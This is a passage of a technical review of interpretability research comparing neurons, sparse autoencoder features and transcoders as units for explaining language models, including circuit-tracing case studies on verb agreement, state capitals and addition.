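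For neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. These inputs all contained ambiguous words, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. Ait Hou and Hwa's corrected measure reclassified only about 10 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 as not polysemantic. They consider this estimate conservative, but by this estimate shared word forms do not explain most of the apparent polysemanticity.

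### From recovered features to the right unit

Recovering features with a dictionary requires learning each feature's direction and then determining which features are active. If the directions are known and suitable, mathematical results guarantee that the number of dimensions needed for the second step grows only in proportion to the number of features active at once, times a logarithm. But training must learn the directions from activations alone, and a dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately without having the right directions. For example, a dictionary with entries for "French" and "noun" can reconstruct the activations on French nouns using two entries. Adding an entry for "French noun" reduces this to one, so training for sparsity favors the extra entry even if the model has only the two general features.

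Dictionaries trained on language models find many readable features, but this doesn't confirm superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that dictionaries can also find readable features without superposition, for instance if the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary don't always have one meaning either. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an autoencoder that must be both sparse and accurate will mix features that often occur together, even in a small dictionary. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 percent of the dictionary features active on ambiguous words didn't distinguish between the senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One of these features was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. They think it responds to word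 form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs may not track particular words at all.

The choice of unit also depends on the text under study. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic, but the rest of the model can distinguish the two kinds of text, and so can a researcher. Someone studying only Python code could treat each neuron as having a single meaning.

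Elhage and colleagues saw a related effect in a toy model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, where the features in each group occurred together. The model stored features from the same group in directions nearly at right angles to each other and let the two groups overlap, so inputs from one group caused almost no interference. Those directions didn't have to line up with neurons, because the model had no privileged basis. In an MLP layer they might, which could help explain why Arora and colleagues, studying only subject-verb agreement, found circuits of neurons as small as circuits of dictionary features.

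## Learned dictionaries as a replacement for neurons

If a layer uses superposition, its features are overlapping combinations of neurons, and researchers have to find those combinations. Bills and colleagues searched for them one at a time, using GPT-4 to explain each candidate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands at once from recorded activations. In 2023 two teams reported that the learned features were easier to explain than neurons, and SAEs soon became one of the field's main tools. Later tests cast doubt on what these dictionaries find, although few of those tests compared SAE features with neurons.

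### From activations to a dictionary and back

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use these two steps:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Here e_i is the encoder's weights for feature i, d_i is the direction of length 1 that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b and c_i are constants. The directions together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

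loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The squared difference penalizes a poor reconstruction. The sum is an L1 penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has two polysemantic neurons. One has an activation of 3 on dates and films, and the other has an activation of 3 on recipes and films. With b at zero, this SAE gives each topic its own feature:

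f_1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with d_1 = (1, 0)

f_2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with d_2 = (0, 1)

f_3 = ReLU(1.41x₁ + 1.41x₂ − 4.24), with d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)

| Topic | Neurons | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Recipes | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| Films | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 4.24 | (3, 3) |

An SAE could also rebuild the film activations by setting f_1 and f_2 to 3 each, but the penalty would be 6λ instead of 4.24λ, so training favors a separate feature for films.

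The penalty also pushes every activation below the value that would give the best reconstruction. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe several variants, including one that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more features than others.

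Researchers can train an SAE on MLP activations, the MLP output or the residual stream. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe what the layer computes. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a layer that deals mainly with word forms. A transcoder for that layer would mostly learn features about word forms, while an SAE trained on the layer's input would have to represent everything the input contains.

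*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP output. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, language models judging whether marked tokens fit a feature's explanation were right 74.6 percent of the time for the SAE and 85.4 percent for the transcoder. But replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's raised Pythia's loss by 1.23 percent, compared with 1.10 percent for the SAE. Adding a direct linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output reduced the transcoder's increase to 0.73 percent, and the explanations were equally good.

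### Rating features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation is above 5. No neuron responds similarly, and the one most correlated with this feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

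To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of 162 of them without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron.

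Features also scored higher than neurons in automated ratings. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations of both and used them to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for features. When it used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit promotes, it was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short summary of the work, calls the features "better units of analysis than individual neurons".

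One person on the team did the human rating, but the gap was too large for small differences in judgment to explain. The choice of model is a bigger limitation. A network that processes all kinds of text with 512 neurons has more need to use each neuron for several features than one with hundreds of thousands, so the gap may be smaller in large models.

Most of the features did not match individual neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that 4 percent of its features could each be explained well by a single neuron. Another 4 percent each required between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread over many.

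Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion in multilayer Pythia models, but their main comparison is weak evidence about neurons. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and compared the features with its coordinates, which they found no easier to interpret than random directions. Even in this comparison, the features' advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. On MLP activations, many features had better explanations than the neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active often enough to be scored.

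*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers a more direct comparison in two larger models. The same language model explained and scored features and neurons, using examples from across the range of activations. To make the neurons sparser, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active on that token. The table gives the median accuracy in judging marked tokens (fuzzing) and whole passages (detection):

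| Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Explanations assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Llama's neurons scored barely above chance, although Choi and colleagues had written fairly successful descriptions of neurons in a chat version of the same model. The two results are compatible because Choi and colleagues described only the strongest activations and treated positive and negative ones separately, whereas this test required one explanation to cover weak activations as well. The table therefore shows that a short phrase rarely describes everything a neuron does, though the neuron's strongest activations may still have a clear meaning.

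In 2024 researchers extended the method to some of the largest models then in use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to GPT-4, and a team at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Grindrod, the Anthropic team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it until Claude talked only about the bridge and said it was the bridge. To do this, the team had to raise the feature's activation above its normal range, and such steering often breaks a model.

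### What a dictionary leaves out

In the example with two neurons, a film passage that activates both neurons at 1.5 instead of 3 activates none of the three features, so the reconstruction is zero. Real SAEs also lose part of the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after layer 2 of a small Pythia model with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent.

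A layer's neurons together make up its activations, whereas a learned dictionary only approximates them. An explanation built from dictionary features therefore omits whatever the dictionary missed, and researchers can't tell from the features alone whether the missing part mattered. In steering experiments, they can avoid some of the damage caused by an imperfect reconstruction by adding the reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen feature changes.

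### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The number of features for a single concept depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 features had three, one active mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features. One large dictionary had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

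Some of these distinctions reflect what the model does. For example, the digit feature gives less support to a following digit, because two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token. But if each larger dictionary divides the features further, no single dictionary size can be taken as the one that lists the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that smaller dictionaries are still useful summaries.

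Absorption is harder to defend. Paulo and colleagues describe a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion". If their directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single "lion" feature that points halfway between them can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "lion" feature that also encodes the first letter, and the general feature stays off on that token. Someone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the L. Transcoders had the same problem about as often as SAEs.

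The features also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. This casts some doubt on the view that a dictionary recovers the model's real units, since two dictionaries that did so should agree. Bricken and colleagues had found some agreement even between two separately trained one-layer models. The median correlation between a feature in one model and its best match in the other was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, but many features still had no close match.

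In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations. They built the activations by adding random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 of 3,200 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Another type of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43 percent and the three other types recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

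The success with equally common features also depended on setting k to the true number of active features, which is unknown for language models. In a similar experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a top-k SAE's recovery rate fell from 98.4 percent at k = 20 to 23.4 percent at k = 50.

### Dictionaries in practical tasks

If dictionary features are the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to build a probe, especially from little or poor data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers that used the model's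 internal vector directly.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had these five methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't improve the average when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression when up to half of the training data was mislabeled. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

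These tests used the residual stream, so they don't show whether MLP neurons would have done better or worse than features. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information. They knew of only one other negative result on a practical task.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published further negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Two members of that team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the probing study, so this evidence is not fully independent. An SAE method also did worse in a test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language, scoring 42.3, while the corresponding method using a direction computed from average activations scored 84.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues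 point out that the two methods acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the standard tests can distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B while restricting what training could change. The "frozen decoder" version kept the dictionary directions at random values. The "frozen encoder" version kept the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

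The best restricted versions came close to the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations predicted which passages activate a feature, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a single feature identified a concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Such an edit might change the features for "Paris" so that the model's answers place the city in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak.

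These figures come from different restricted versions, and no single one matched the trained SAE on everything. For one type of SAE, the results were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

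The probing result is the easiest to understand, because the test picks the best match for the concept from the dictionary's 73,728 features, and among so many random features, some will match by chance. On interpretability, about 30 percent of the features with a frozen encoder had explanations that were right more than 70 percent of the time. This resembles the result of the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in BERT's coordinates.

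The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to an unrelated direction that training finds useful. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. This SAE's encoder was also free to change, so training could shape which texts activate each feature. Its good explanations are therefore weak evidence that random dictionaries are interpretable. However, a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, so the directions seem to matter less to that test than the test's users had assumed.

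### The case for keeping the dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not judging SAEs. Across the models and layers they studied, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variation than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore improves a dictionary, but often by less than researchers had assumed.

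Another reply is that probing tests the wrong use of dictionaries. A researcher who can already label examples of a concept can train a probe and has little need for a dictionary, which is more useful for finding concepts the researcher didn't know to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can support this kind of exploration. For example, Bricken and colleagues found the feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which they had no reason to look for. Unlike the ratings, though, this benefit is hard to measure, and browsing neurons can also turn up surprises.

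Defenders can also cite successes on particular tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies in which SAE features helped remove a bias from a classifier and stop a model from producing a certain kind of code when labeled data was scarce. They add that each study examined a single example and that the alternatives tested varied in quality.

### How far the field had moved by 2025

By 2025 many researchers no longer treated the neuron as the default unit of analysis. Paulo and colleagues wrote that it was "now widely recognized" that most neurons are polysemantic, and recommended that interpretability researchers shift their focus from SAEs trained on MLP outputs to transcoders. Critics of dictionaries mostly turned to probes and residual stream directions, and seldom tested neurons as an alternative.

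Research on neurons continued in 2024 and 2025, when Choi and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Kopf and colleagues all developed new ways to describe them. The strongest evidence against using neurons was still that short explanations predict their activity poorly, especially when that activity is weak. This is a good reason to prefer features when labeling the parts of a model one by one. It doesn't show whether features are also better for tracing how a model produces a particular answer. For that, a researcher can study a few neurons on a narrow range of text and doesn't need one phrase to cover everything they do.

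## Neurons as the parts of a circuit

To trace how a model produces an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for one behavior. Its nodes are single units, such as neurons or dictionary features, and its edges are the influences of earlier nodes on later ones. A neuron that is active at two positions in the text counts as two nodes, because its effect can differ between them. In a paper presented at ICML 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of dictionary features, at least on one standard test. For several years before that, most researchers had believed that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful.

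### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test a circuit C by running the model with every node outside C fixed at its average over many inputs. They then compute a number m that measures the behavior. For "The parents", m might be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all nodes fixed at their averages, two ratios describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

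completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M∖C is the model with only the circuit's own nodes fixed at their averages. Suppose m is 4.2 in the intact model, 0.2 with all nodes fixed, 3.8 when only the circuit is active, and 0.6 when everything except the circuit is active. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.9, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

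Researchers need both numbers because models contain backups. If two groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, a circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness will also be 1, because the other group produces the verb just as well, which shows that the circuit leaves something out.

### Why researchers turned to dictionary features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared circuits of SAE features with circuits of neurons in the smallest Pythia model. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb after four kinds of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few features destroyed the performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

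Features also did better than neurons in an application. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions but relied on their gender. When the researchers ablated the features that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Ablating neurons instead raised it to only 75.5 percent.

The comparison of circuit sizes favored the features in one respect. Marks and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node. They acknowledged that such a node isn't fairly comparable to a neuron, because it contains everything the SAE missed at that point. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, the circuits performed severely worse. They also used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it.

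In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For comparison, they also used the model's own neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero because stronger activations are easier to interpret. The transcoders did substantially better than these neurons on every measure.

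However, thresholding discards part of what the neurons do, and Arora and colleagues point out that the study didn't test the same tracing method with all neurons intact. Ameisen and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers could use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features and still gain useful insights.

A transcoder can also misrepresent the order of a model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged the successive Copenhagen features into features in layer 1, so its graph was shorter and easier to read but omitted the reinforcement. If the model does work through such a chain, the graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer. A circuit made of neurons avoids this risk because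 neurons are parts of the model itself.

### Activations instead of outputs

Earlier circuit comparisons usually treated coordinates of the MLP output as neurons, but the MLP output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues repeated the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B with both MLP outputs and MLP activations. They used pairs of sentences that differed from each other in grammatical number, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to evaluate it. For each kind of node, they ranked nodes by estimated influence and kept the top k. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs.

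The down-projection helps explain this. An active neuron adds a vector with 4,096 entries to Llama's residual stream. If all the entries matter about equally to the choice of verb, a circuit of outputs needs about 2,000 nodes to preserve half of the neuron's effect, while a circuit of activations needs only one node to preserve all of it.

Arora and colleagues also attribute the difference to the privileged basis, and their measurements fit this explanation. The top few activations accounted for a larger share of total estimated influence than the top few nodes of other kinds did. The most influential activations were spread over many layers, while nearly all the most influential output coordinates were in the last two layers. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs.

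Changing the nodes removed most of the features' advantage on Llama, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. The remaining gap came from the method for estimating each node's influence.

### Estimating influence with one backward pass

The most direct way to measure a neuron's influence is to change its activation and rerun the model, but Llama has too many neurons to test one by one, so researchers use gradients. One backward pass computes how sensitive m is to a tiny change in each neuron's activation. Multiplying this gradient by the activation estimates the neuron's contribution to m.

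The slope at a single point can give a misleading estimate of an input's contribution. The Swish function in Llama's neurons reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when its input is −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, although the actual contribution is about −0.28.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope at several points. Marks and colleagues used this method, and Dai and colleagues had earlier applied it to knowledge neurons. In the experiments on Llama, integrated gradients took ten backward passes and was still imprecise.

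RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced it under this name in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. Researchers first run the model normally and record its internal values. They then treat three kinds of value as constants: the number each rescaling step divides by, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside each Swish function. A backward pass through this simplified model gives a slope for every neuron. They multiply each slope by the neuron's activation or, for a pair of sentences, by the difference between its activations on the two.

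In the Swish example, the sigmoid of −1.28 is 0.22. RelP holds this factor constant, so the slope is 0.22 and the estimated contribution is −1.28 × 0.22, or −0.28, which is correct. Because 0.22 is also the average slope of Swish between 0 and −1.28, integrated gradients would give the same answer if it used enough points. In a whole network the two methods can disagree, because changing one activation also alters later rescaling steps and attention weights, and RelP leaves out these effects while integrated gradients includes them.

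Gated neurons require one more rule, because they multiply two readings of the stream. If the gate reading is 4 and the other reading is 3, the activation is 4 × 0.98 × 3, or about 11.8. Multiplying each reading by its slope gives 11.8 in both cases, so the two results add up to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two readings. Without this "half rule", every gated layer along a path would double the path's score.

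Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked such estimates against patching experiments on pairs of prompts, using a task in which the model must work out which of two people received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients.

RelP should underrate some neurons, though, because it holds the rescaling factor and the attention weights constant. This hides the effects of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, which act through the rescaling step, and of the neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, which changes where an attention head attends. These omissions can't inflate the reported faithfulness, because Arora and colleagues evaluated the finished circuits in the original model.

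### About 200 neurons for choosing a verb

With RelP, about 200 MLP activations were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neurons did as well as the SAE features. RelP only slightly improved circuits of MLP-output features and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features. Neurons still did well when the researchers searched for circuits without paired sentences, and when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages.

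A better estimate of influence alone had not been enough. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already applied RelP to Marks and colleagues' test, with the same definition of a neuron, and still needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the smallest Pythia model's performance. It is less clear how much of the later improvement came from using activations and how much from using Llama, which is over 100 times larger and has gated neurons.

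RelP's advantage also seems to depend on the size of the nodes. Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test whether neuron circuits can also be interpreted, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question. They traced the influence of Llama's neurons on its five highest-scoring next tokens and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the total score.

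This left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that matched those found in Claude. Six neurons concern the word "capital", six the word "state", two Dallas and two Texas. Four promote the names of capitals, and three promote "Austin".

The group names partly reflect the question. According to the descriptions, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

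The researchers tested the groups by steering them with a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Steering any group except "state" changed Llama's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, Llama named the capital of a different state. The most influential neuron in the group that promotes capitals is the layer-23 neuron that can switch Llama's answer from the capital to the state. This switch suggests that Llama works out the state as a step toward finding the capital.

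A second case study relied less on reading descriptions. The researchers gave Llama all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose influence depended on the last digit of the sum. They measured this as the probability that a neuron's influence is greater on a random sum ending in a given digit, such as 1, than on a random sum ending in a different digit. Chance is 0.5, and one neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999. Its automatic description refers to the word "and" before lists and doesn't mention sums.

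As a check, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. Ordinary addition gives a model little reason to compute remainders after division by 3 or 7, and the values for such numbers stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to have turned up just because many candidates were searched. Other researchers had already found neurons of this kind, but the new experiment showed that these neurons contribute to the model's answer.

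### How far the result reaches

The 200 neurons in the verb test carry only the difference between singular and plural. All other nodes stay at their averages over similar sentences, so the model retains whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. Marks and colleagues describe this baseline as a model that has information about the task but not about the specific input. The feature circuits also carry only the singular-plural difference, so the comparison is fair, but circuits for more varied text may be much larger. The test without paired sentences doesn't show whether they are, because its sentences followed the same templates.

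Counting neurons also leaves out the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) reports that neurons in different layers depend on one another in a sparse, structured way, but sparse connections can still be far too many to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes addressing this problem by training models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

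The claim that neurons are as sparse as learned features applies to SAE features. The verb test didn't include transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues had preferred. The Dallas example compares neurons with transcoder features only by the groups people recognized in each. Shabalin and Piotrowski later examined how transcoder features relate to neurons.

Some of the Dallas circuit's clarity also comes from the researchers' choices. They first excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. We can probably learn little about state capitals from these neurons, but Llama may still need them to answer. The researchers then chose 23 of 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the six groups leave the other 234 mostly unexplained. They also chose the steering factors, some of which could push activations well outside their normal range.

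Circuits of dictionary features have similar problems. Ameisen and colleagues left "boring" but necessary features out of their simplified diagrams and did not measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explained. Their graphs often contained hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, say that graphs built with cross-layer transcoders have thousands of nodes, even on short prompts. Arora and colleagues also admit that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is too large for people to interpret easily.

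### Grouping and explaining neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, released in April 2026, the same four researchers tried to remove the manual work. They first replaced top-activating examples, the usual evidence about what a neuron does. These examples highlight the token on which a neuron is active, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A neuron's effect can also appear at a later token. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

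The system therefore makes two lists for each neuron in a circuit. One records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. Two neurons belong in the same group if both lists are similar. The system computes a similarity for each list, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If the similarity is 0.9 for the inputs and 0.1 for the outputs, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions are therefore put in different groups.

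This matters for steering because neurons with opposite effects would partly cancel each other out. When the researchers divided the neurons from the state-capital questions into 16 groups, 0.1 percent of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on all the tokens measured, compared with 14.4 percent for k-means, a standard clustering method. They still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

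Language models then wrote separate explanations of each group's inputs and outputs. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the language models' explanations of inputs scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for an expert's. For outputs, the language models' explanations scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. These comparisons somewhat favor the language models, since each of their explanations was the best of 20 attempts. In addition, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the explanations of outputs and predicted the effects used to score them.

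A simpler approach may be enough for familiar questions. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model sorted features or neurons into groups using only their descriptions. For 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step.

The researchers then ran their whole system on the state-capital questions, with 64 groups. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas question. Ablating a group the system had labeled as promoting the first token of a capital made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Ablating a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Most groups had little effect when ablated alone, so the clear cases are again only part of the circuit.

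A second application examined a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 rewordings of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Another language model judged 28 percent of the answers to the original prompt harmful. Ablating a group of 13 neurons, which the system had labeled as redirecting the conversation toward safety, raised this share to 88 percent. It also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 percent, so the ablation affected more than the model's caution. Ablating a different group reduced the harmful answers to zero, but the researchers think those neurons help Llama follow instructions in general.

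## Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders for circuit analysis because neurons seemed unsuitable. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that runs through an MLP layer can become too large to handle. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole layer. After Arora and colleagues found small circuits made of neurons, it was less clear what transcoders added. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their most active features are close copies of single neurons.

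Earlier evidence suggested that features differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that SAE features did not correlate strongly with individual neurons. Automatic explanations also predicted the activity of 100 random features significantly better than that of 100 random neurons. But those features came from the residual stream, whereas a transcoder's features describe a single MLP layer and so are more likely to resemble its neurons.

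### One gated neuron as two units

For a gated neuron, call the gate reading g and the other reading u, so that the activation is σ(g)·u. When g is well above zero, σ(g) is close to g and the activation is close to g·u, which can be rewritten as

g·u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

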